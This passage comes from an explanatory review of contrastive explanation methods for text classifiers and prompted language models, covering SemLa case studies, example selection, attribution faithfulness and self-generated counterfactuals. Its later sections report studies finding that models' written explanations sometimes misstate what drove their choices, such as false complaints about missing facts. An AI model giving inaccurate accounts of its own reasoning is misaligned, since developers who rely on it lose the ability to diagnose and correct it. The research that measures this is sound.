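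Battogtokh and colleagues ran a better test by training the classifier further on a small set of texts. The set contained top-up questions without the word "card", and questions with that word from the labels that the classifier had confused with top-ups. This removed all the confusions between those labels and top_up_by_card_charge, and accuracy rose to 88.90 per cent. With a larger set of texts from the same labels, not selected by the word "card", some confusions remained and accuracy rose only to 88.77 per cent.

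Extra training on confusing labels might help whatever the cause of the errors, so the comparison between the two sets matters most. It supports the diagnosis, but the increases were seven and three texts out of 3,080. A difference of four texts could easily come from chance variation in training, and Battogtokh and colleagues don't report repeating the experiment. They also chose which labels to repair by looking at errors in the test texts and apparently measured the improvement on the same texts, so the improvement might be smaller on new texts.

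The labels may also be unreliable. *Efficient Intent Detection with Dual Sentence Encoders* (2020), which introduced BANKING77, acknowledges that some of its labels partly overlap, and *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (2024) mentions criticism of their accuracy. If an annotator mislabelled one of the three texts, a third of the evidence for this confusion would disappear.

If a one-word explanation had named "card", the developer would have known which word to investigate and might well have thought of the same repair. But they might also have concluded that the classifier didn't connect "card" with spare cards at all. The examples suggested that it connected the word with both labels, so the problem was the relative strength of the two connections. Masking "card" and reporting the drop in each logit would also have shown this, and would have measured the difference in strength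 that Battogtokh and colleagues had to infer.

A one-word method might not have named "card". If "card" supported both labels equally, it would score zero, like "medical" in the invented biography. Showing that "card" is linked to both labels doesn't rule this out without comparing the strengths of the two links.

### A country that no cancelled reservation mentioned

The other case comes from CLINC150. The most frequent confusion on its 4,500 test texts was between the labels vaccines and cancel_reservation, which seem unrelated.

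Battogtokh and colleagues found no connection in the words on the map, so they switched to SemLa's concepts, which group words under more general ideas. They found that all of the misclassified texts about vaccines mentioned Cuba. None of the texts that belonged to cancel_reservation did, but they mentioned Spain, Mexico, America, China and Zimbabwe. They concluded that the classifier had probably treated "cuba" as similar to the other countries' names.

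A one-word explanation would have given the developer "cuba". The developer would probably search the texts about cancelled reservations for that word and find nothing. They might then dismiss the word as a quirk, or add a few vaccine questions about Cuba to the training data. The other texts suggest a more general fix, adding vaccine questions that name many different countries.

The examples therefore added more here than in the banking case, where the developer could see the connection with "card" in the labels' names. The connection with "cuba" depended on texts that contained different words. A developer might have guessed that countries were involved, but would still have needed to discover that people name countries when they cancel reservations.

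The developer discovered this by viewing all the texts of a label together. A single contrast text might not have named a country, and if it had, the developer couldn't have known whether that was typical of the label or a coincidence.

Battogtokh and colleagues did not test the explanation by changing the texts. A developer could replace "cuba" in the misclassified questions with "spain", then with a word for a place that isn't a country, such as "school". If the error remained with "spain" but disappeared with "school", country names would be a likely cause. The developer could also check vaccine questions that the classifier labelled correctly. Some of these may also name countries, since people often ask about vaccines before they travel. If so, a country's name can't be the whole reason for the error.

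### The explanation changes with the examples

In the invented banking example, a developer could choose "Can my daughter have her own card?" instead of "How do I order a spare card?" as the example text for getting_spare_card. The word "daughter" would then be strongly linked to the correct label, and "another" might be only weakly linked to it. The explanation would change even though the classifier and its mistake stayed the same.

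A tool therefore needs a rule for choosing examples. The idea of using the nearest case with a different label is an old one: *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (2023), a survey, cites a paper on the "nearest unlike neighbor" from 1995. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) defines the contrast for an input $x$ as

$$\tilde{x} = \underset{x_k:\; y_k \neq f(x)}{\operatorname{argmin}}\; \lVert x - x_k \rVert$$

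where $x_k$ is a training case, $y_k$ is its label and $f(x)$ is the classifier's output. This guarantees a realistic example, but it accepts any label except the predicted one. With 77 labels, the nearest such text may have neither the predicted label nor the gold label. To explain an error, the rule should require $y_k$ to be the gold label.

The choice also depends on how one measures closeness. Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues tested 14 measures on images, texts and tables in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (2020). In one test, they randomly merged a dataset's labels into two groups and trained a classifier to tell the groups apart. They then checked whether the training example that a measure ranked closest to a test case had the same original label as that case.

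This resembles a problem with broad labels such as "Refund", which can cover both complaints and requests. A useful example for explaining a complaint should be another complaint. The dot product of the classifier's final vectors passed the test in 28 per cent of cases on average, and cosine similarity, which ignores the vectors' lengths, passed in 64 per cent. The best measure passed in 75 per cent by comparing the gradients of two cases (the directions in which each would change the classifier's weights during training).

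The dot product does badly because it tends to give long vectors higher scores. Suppose the misclassified text has the vector (1, 0). An example with exactly the same vector has a dot product of 1 with it, while an example at (3, 3) has a dot product of 3, although it points in a different direction. A few training examples with long vectors can therefore appear as the closest match for many unrelated cases. SemLa uses the dot product to arrange texts on its map. If SemLa also uses the dot product to choose examples, a developer should check whether the same few texts keep coming up.

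Showing several examples would make the explanation depend less on any one of them, but the nearest texts may all be nearly the same. Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues (2024) criticise existing methods for this in *AIDE* and propose choosing contrasting examples that differ from one another. For getting_spare_card, a varied set could include a request for a relative's card, a question about the cost of a second card and a question about how many cards one account can have. A link that appeared with all three would be better evidence about the label than a link that appeared with only one.

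### What the links have to do with the classifier's decision

Battogtokh and colleagues tested whether the links in their earlier framework were faithful, but they report no such test for the links in SemLa.

As with attention, a word's vector may contain information from other words. In "What is the fee for topping up by card?", the vector for "card" may carry information about fees and top-ups. A strong link between "card" in this text and "card" in the customer's question could therefore partly reflect other words. Opitz, Möller and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation*, warn that such links can be misleading for this reason.

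They recommend methods that trace the similarity back to the words as they enter the model. *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders* (2023) gives every pair of words a contribution, and the sum of these contributions is guaranteed to approach the model's actual similarity. In an example from Opitz and colleagues, the similarity was 0.618 and the sum was off by 0.001. The method needs two backward passes through the model for each number in a text's vector, or 1,536 passes for the 768 numbers in BERT-base, which is practical for a single error.

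But even a perfect account of why two texts are similar doesn't fully explain why the classifier chose a label. An ordinary classifier doesn't look up examples when it labels a text. It uses each label's row of weights, which training builds up from the vectors of all the training texts. If the encoder stayed fixed and the weights started near zero, the logit for label $i$ would be

$$z_i = w_i \cdot h \approx \sum_k \alpha_{ik}\,(h_k \cdot h)$$

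Here $h_k$ is the vector of training text $k$, and $\alpha_{ik}$ is positive if the text has label $i$ and negative if it doesn't. The logit is a weighted sum of the new text's similarities to every training text. About 10,000 of BANKING77's 13,083 texts are for training, so one example accounts for one of about 10,000 terms. The nearest text may not be an important term. If the classifier learned to label it correctly early in training, later steps hardly used it, so its weight is small.

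The formula is only approximate because, in practice, training also changes the encoder. It still suggests that SemLa's views of whole labels are a useful addition to its pairs of examples, because a pattern found in many texts, such as the names of countries, can affect the logit through many terms at once.

For some classifiers, comparing examples is much closer to how the model actually decides. In their first round of interviews, Battogtokh and colleagues demonstrated SemLa with a BERT model that chooses among five labels by measuring a text's distance from one example of each. This model picks the top-up label over the spare-card label because the text is closer to the top-up example. The classifiers in the "card" and "cuba" cases were trained in the ordinary way, so the examples in those cases illustrate what the classifiers may have learned.

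Masking would also test whether the links affected the decision in those cases. If the classifier confused the labels because of "card", masking that word in each of the three texts should narrow the gap between the two logits. This test would take three extra runs.

### What the experts said

Battogtokh and colleagues evaluated SemLa by interviewing people who build or study text classifiers. Three experts from industry took part in the first round. Five took part in the second: two of the original three, one of their colleagues, and two academic researchers. The interviews lasted about 90 minutes. The experts used the tool for set tasks while describing their thoughts, then answered a survey.

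All three experts in the first round strongly agreed that SemLa was useful and that it clarified individual predictions. The two most involved in developing models named the graphs of word links and similarities as the most innovative and useful part. In the second round, all five experts strongly agreed that the tool helped them understand individual predictions and identify a model's weaknesses. Four strongly agreed that it helped distinguish similar labels, and one agreed.

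These ratings are encouraging, particularly as the experts knew other explanation tools such as LIME. But some of the experts had helped shape SemLa. One took part throughout its design and had worked with the researchers on their earlier framework. Experts in the first round also asked for a way to compare models, so the researchers added a comparison mode. All five experts in the second round praised it, which is unsurprising because they or their colleagues had requested it. The two academics are more independent, but they are too few to support a general conclusion.

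The survey also measured whether the experts felt they understood the errors, not whether they had found the right causes. An unfaithful link between two instances of "card" would look just as convincing as a faithful one. Some experts asked how SemLa calculates the strength of its links, and Battogtokh and colleagues acknowledge that omitting such details can make the tool less transparent. They also advise against fully trusting any single explanation method, which is why SemLa shows several measures of word importance alongside the examples.

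The evaluation also didn't compare the examples with a contrastive score or a minimal edit, so it can't show how much the examples add to a one-word answer. Researchers could test this by planting known faults in a classifier, as Jacovi and colleagues and Ross and colleagues did, and giving one group of developers only the strongest distinguishing word and another group the example texts as well. They could then compare how often each group identified the fault and whether its repairs worked on new texts.

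## When the classifier is a prompted language model

Instead of training a classifier, a company can give a general language model the customer's message, a list of labels and an instruction to pick one. Like T5, the model writes the label as text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and has no row of weights for "late delivery". This changes what a developer can measure when the label is wrong.

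If the weights are open, the developer can read the logits of "late" and "lost" at the point where the label begins and use the gap between them in place of the gap between two labels. This only works if the first token settles the label. For "late delivery" and "late refund", the gap would be zero for every message. The developer can then compare whole labels instead, by adding up the log probabilities of their tokens:

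$$\log p(c \mid x) = \sum_k \log p(c_k \mid x, c_1, \ldots, c_{k-1})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $c_k$ is the $k$-th token of label $c$.

Another solution is to give each label a letter and have the model answer with the letter, but models can prefer some letters to others. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, shuffled the options and still found uneven choices, mostly because of Llama-3.1-8B. Rastogi also couldn't read letter probabilities from a reasoning model in any of 425 attempts, because the model's first token always began its reasoning. Measuring the gap after the reasoning wouldn't help much. Once the model has written "so the parcel is late", the label depends mostly on that sentence, and the developer still has to explain why the model wrote it.

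A closed model may return only text. Masking words still works, but one run shows only whether the label changed. If the model samples its answers at random, the developer can run each version of the message 100 times and count the labels to roughly estimate their probabilities. The only other evidence is the model's own explanation of its decision.

### Three ways to divide the gap between two words

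In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig adapted three scoring methods to the gap between two possible next words. If $x_i$ is the vector of word $i$ and $x_{-i}$ is the text without that word, the scores are

$$S_{\text{norm}}(i) = \big\lVert \nabla_{x_i}(z_P - z_Q) \big\rVert_1$$

$$S_{\text{grad} \times \text{input}}(i) = \nabla_{x_i}(z_P - z_Q) \cdot x_i$$

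$$S_{\text{erasure}}(i) = \big[z_P(x) - z_Q(x)\big] - \big[z_P(x_{-i}) - z_Q(x_{-i})\big]$$

Eberle and colleagues used the first two to explain classifiers. If the gradient for a word is (0.3, −0.2) and the word's vector is (1, 2), the gradient's L1 norm is 0.5, which suggests that the word is important but doesn't show which label it favours. Gradient times input gives 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1, so the word counts slightly for the foil. Erasure measures how much removing a word narrows the gap, as in the tables for the invented biography.

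Yin and Neubig's example is GPT-2 completing "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Ordinary explanations usually gave the highest score to the word just before the blank, which mainly shows that the next word should end in "-ing". Contrastive explanations highlighted "dog" when the foil was "crying" and "stop" when it was "walking".

They then tested whether explanations helped people predict which of two words GPT-2 preferred. Ten graduate students in machine learning made 4,000 predictions, 800 for each kind of help. GPT-2 preferred the correct word in half of the cases.

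| Help | Correct predictions | When GPT-2 was right | When GPT-2 was wrong | Rated useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 74.5% | 48.3% | – |
| Gradient × input, ordinary | 64.0% | 78.3% | 49.8% | 62.1% |
| Gradient × input, contrastive | 65.6% | 79.0% | 52.3% | 63.9% |
| Erasure, ordinary | 63.1% | 79.0% | 47.3% | 46.5% |
| Erasure, contrastive | 64.6% | 77.0% | 52.3% | 64.9% |

Yin and Neubig report that the foil significantly improved predictions, after adjusting for differences between participants and word pairs. But the improvement was about 1.6 points, and with 800 predictions per row, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 2.4. When GPT-2 was wrong, people with a contrastive explanation were right little more than half the time. The largest effect was on how useful people found the erasure scores, which doesn't show that the scores helped them.

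GPT-2 is now very old, but Tan and colleagues still recommend the logit difference for explaining language models' errors. The low correlations for T5 may mean that a foil matters more when a model generates its labels.

Later work shows that the gap may not match what the model writes. Rastogi measured models' choices both from the probabilities of the letters and from their written answers. In four of six comparisons of where an edit had more effect, the two measures gave opposite results. A developer should therefore check that a word with a high score also changes the written label.

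### Asking a model to change its own label

A prompted model can also edit the text it classifies. In the usual test, the model labels a text, rewrites the text so that it would assign a different label, and then labels the rewritten text in a new session. Researchers call the rewritten text a self-generated counterfactual explanation. Unlike in MiCE, the classifier does its own editing and normally gets only one attempt.

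*Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) tested seven open models with a randomly chosen foil and counted an edit as successful only if it produced that foil. The table shows the flip rate and the average size of successful edits as a share of the longer text.

| Model | Film review sentences (2 labels) | Financial tweets (3 labels) | Sentence pairs (3 labels) |
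|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 42%, 80% | 65%, 57% | 61%, 41% |
| Llama 70B | 94%, 42% | 88%, 48% | 87%, 38% |
| Mistral 7B | 84%, 76% | 82%, 45% | 58%, 29% |
| Mistral 24B | 98%, 48% | 82%, 34% | 84%, 34% |
| Gemma 9B | 98%, 59% | 86%, 42% | 91%, 45% |
| Gemma 27B | 99%, 72% | 75%, 51% | 23%, 40% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 92%, 49% | 77%, 35% | 72%, 34% |

When checked in a new session, most edits changed the label to the foil, but they often replaced half the text or more. When the model could still see the earlier conversation, DeepSeek-R1's flip rate on the film sentences fell from 92 to 54 per cent, while Mistral 24B's on the tweets rose from 82 to 100. A developer who asks for an edit and checks it in the same chat may therefore get a misleading result.

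*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* compared ten Llama and Qwen models and found that larger ones were much better at editing a text so that their own label for it changed. On film reviews, the flip rate rose from 3 per cent for the smallest Llama to 82 per cent for the largest, and from 17 to 94 per cent for Qwen. Each doubling in size added about 12 percentage points on average. The largest Llama changed 12 per cent of the review, and the largest Qwen changed 22 per cent. Larger models also made a greater share of their changes in passages that people had marked as evidence, but that share was at most about 60 per cent.

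The study also tried having the model list the important words before editing them. It concludes that this made the edits smaller and closer to people's evidence but less faithful. The results don't clearly support the claim about faithfulness. Compared with the plain instruction, listing the words first raised the flip rate in 11 of 20 cases and lowered it in 9. For the largest models on film reviews, the rate rose from 82 to 89 per cent for Llama and fell from 94 to 83 per cent for Qwen.

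### Edits that overshoot or fall short

These studies could measure the size of an edit, but not the size of the smallest edit that would have changed the label. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) solved this by using descriptions with only two to four facts. In one task, a model read a house's floor area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, then decided whether the house cost more than $1.5 million. There were only 1,600 possible houses, so they could run the model on all of them and find the one nearest the original that received the other label.

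They measured the distance between two houses as the average difference across the $p$ facts, each divided by its full range:

$$d(x, x') = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{k=1}^{p} \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\max_k - \min_k}$$

The overshoot is the distance to the model's edit minus the distance to the nearest house with the other label. It is 0 for a perfect edit. Mayne and colleagues asked for an edit of any size and, separately, for the smallest edit that would change the label. The table gives the results for houses, with the overshoot averaged over successful edits only.

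| Model | Free edit: label changed | Overshoot | Smallest edit: label changed | Overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 0.32 | 15% | 0.01 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 0.41 | 10% | 0.01 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 92% | 0.35 | 13% | 0.01 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 78% | 0.30 | 21% | 0.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100% | 0.37 | 18% | 0.07 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 0.38 | 19% | 0.05 |
| o3 | 100% | 0.42 | 40% | 0.01 |

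The free edits worked because they were extreme. When o3 had to make a house expensive, it produced the largest possible house 46 per cent of the time. That edit succeeds, but it doesn't show which fact mattered or how large a change was needed. The equivalent for the parcel message would be to replace it with "My parcel is lost."

When the models tried to make the smallest edit, they usually changed too little. The low overshoot in the last column overstates how well they did, because a tiny edit can succeed only if the house was already close to the boundary. Across all three tasks, the models found an edit of exactly the smallest size 15 per cent of the time.

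Mayne and colleagues looked for the cause of the failed edits. The boundary was fairly stable. On an income task, 91 per cent of Llama's failed edits still failed under 50 different wordings of the question. The reasoning models could also compare distances almost perfectly. But in 30 of DeepSeek-R1 70B's reasoning traces, the model never tried to predict its own answer to the edited description, and often wrote as if some other model would label it. Instructing it to predict its own answers raised its success rate only from 21 to 23 per cent.

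All seven models are now well behind the best ones. Newer models may do better, but the more capable of the seven were not clearly better at the task. The results also come from short lists of facts, whereas in ordinary messages a single word such as "terrible" can often be swapped for its opposite.

When the model relabels an edited text in a new session, the result gives a developer evidence about the model's behaviour, whether or not the model can correctly explain why the edit works. An untested edit is only a guess, so it is better to test each edit and send the failures back for another attempt, as iFlip does.

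### Asking the model "why P rather than Q?"

The simplest approach is to ask the model why it chose one label rather than another. For the parcel message, it might write: "The blank tracking page suggests a lost parcel, but waiting since Tuesday suggests a delay, and the customer never mentions a loss." This answer does much of what Battogtokh and colleagues ask for by relating parts of the message to each label, naming the aspects involved and mentioning something that is missing. A minimal edit or a single score can't do all of this.

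But the answer may misdescribe how the model chose the label. In the earlier invented table, masking "tracking" *raised* the logit of "lost parcel" by 2, so the word counted against that label. If the prompted model behaved the same way, the sentence about the blank page would be a false account of the decision, even though it interprets the message sensibly. A developer who believed it would wrongly conclude that the model had counted the clue in favor of "lost parcel" but given it too little weight.

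Rastogi's main experiment comes closest to directly testing such answers. Language models chose among four or six candidates, each with a short profile, then named one they had ruled out and what its profile lacked. About 32 per cent of the specific complaints were false because the profile contained the supposedly missing fact.

For the others, Rastogi added the missing information and asked again. In one case, Llama-3.1-8B was asked which film's director died later, and ruled out *The Hole in the Wall* because its profile didn't mention the director's death. Rastogi added a sentence saying the director died in 2010, which was false, but the test only needed the profile to state a date. The model switched to *The Hole in the Wall*. When Rastogi instead added an irrelevant sentence of similar length, the model kept its original choice.

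When three models chose among four candidates, in 25 cases only the missing fact moved the choice to the rejected candidate, and in 7 only the irrelevant sentence did. The difference was significant, but the two sentences had the same effect in nearly 350 other cases. The difference was not significant when the same models chose among six candidates (32 cases against 15) or when three other models chose among four (10 against 6).

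The clearest result was that, with six candidates, an irrelevant sentence changed the model's choice more often when it was in the rejected candidate's profile than when it was in the profile of a candidate the model hadn't mentioned (36 cases against 9). The rejected candidate was often the model's second choice, which any change may promote more easily. A test of a contrastive answer therefore needs to include an irrelevant edit in the same place, or it will overestimate the effect of the stated reason.

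These results don't show that most of the reasons were false. A missing date can be one of several reasons for rejecting a candidate, in which case supplying it wouldn't change the choice. In a text classifier, measuring the gap between two labels' scores could detect such partial effects. The experiment was also limited to models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, and the models picked the foil themselves.

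### Do written explanations mention the words that caused an error?

Patil (2025), in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, compared DeepSeek-R1's explanations of its correct and incorrect labels for film reviews, news articles and encyclopedia entries. Patil trained simple linear classifiers on the same tasks to find words that support or oppose each label. DeepSeek-R1's explanations mentioned more supporting words and fewer opposing words when its label was correct than when it was incorrect.

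This could mean that explanations of errors reveal the words that misled the model, which would be useful. There is some support for this, since removing the opposing words from news articles raised DeepSeek-R1's accuracy to 87.7 per cent, compared with 85.4 per cent after removing random words. But Patil's description of the setup suggests that "supporting" and "opposing" referred to the label chosen by the linear classifier. If that classifier was right and DeepSeek-R1 was wrong, a word that supported DeepSeek-R1's label could count as opposing. The pattern would then show only that explanations mention words that fit the label being explained. Patil also points out that a match with another classifier's words doesn't show what DeepSeek-R1 relied on.

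*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) tests faithfulness more directly. It uses another language model to alter concepts in the question, then compares the concepts that change the answer with those the explanation implies were influential. On medical questions, it found that some explanations made misleading claims about which evidence had influenced the model. An explanation can also be partly faithful. For one legal text, *NeuroFaith* found that two of the three concepts in the model's explanation were important to its prediction.

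*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports the more optimistic finding that models' explanations help to predict their behaviour. It criticises tests like that of Matton and colleagues for changing one concept at a time, which can miss the effects of combinations, and instead compares real cases that differ in only a few features. The two findings are compatible, because an explanation can leave out an important influence and still improve predictions.

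None of these studies tests a claim that a word supports both labels but one more strongly. With open weights, the test would be fairly simple. A developer could turn the model's answer into a list of claims, such as "'waiting' supports both labels" or "'tracking' supports lost parcel", then mask each word and check whether the two labels' log probabilities change as claimed. The developer could also ask the model to write the claims as a table with one column per label.

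### Training models to report what influenced them

Ordinary training does little to make a model describe its own decisions accurately. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, tried to train models to do this. For each training text, they masked one word at a time and found the word whose masking most reduced the probability of the model's label. They then trained Tulu-2 models, which are based on Llama-2, on 50,000 examples with that word as the correct answer to "which word mattered most?"

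They counted an answer as faithful if masking the named word changed the label. For tweets, the share of faithful answers rose from 12 to 30 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 14 to 26 per cent for the 13-billion-parameter model. The share rose in five of the six combinations of model and task, but fell from 25 to 20 per cent for the smaller model on news articles.

The trained model's 30 per cent is close to the most that one-word answers could achieve, because many labels don't depend on any single word. In a sample of 1,000 training tweets, masking the most influential word changed the smaller model's label only 34 per cent of the time.

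Training on one kind of explanation also improved the others. A model trained to name the important word became better at editing the text to change its label, although the two kinds of answer look different. This suggests that the model learned something about its own decisions as well as a format. But the training examples identified the word that mattered most for the predicted label, without comparing that label to a foil. To train contrastive answers, one could choose the word that most affects the gap between two labels, or record a word's effect on each label.

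Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tested whether a model can explain itself better than another model can. They added a hint such as "Hint: B" to multiple-choice questions and trained models to predict whether Qwen3-8B's answer would change without the hint, and to what. A trained copy of Qwen3-8B got both parts right 83 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B trained on the same examples. Without training, Qwen3-8B scored 9 per cent. It predicted a change only 9 per cent of the time, although the answer changed in about half of cases.

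A model could learn to predict the effect of hints from the questions alone, but Qwen's advantage over Llama suggests that Qwen also used information about itself. However, the hints were all of one kind, and Qwen knew which part of the prompt the question was about, so its task was easier than finding the influential word in a customer's message.

For a single error, a developer can get the same information more reliably by deleting the word and running the model again. Trained reports would be more useful for influences that are hard to delete. Li and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B to describe individual directions in its hidden vectors, then tested it on differences between the vectors of two texts. It described these differences less accurately than individual directions, but better than a copy without this training. Describing the direction between two labels in this way might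 identify the aspect that separates them, which neither masking nor a logit gap can do. Li and colleagues did not try this, and they warn that developers must check such descriptions by experiment when the stakes are high.
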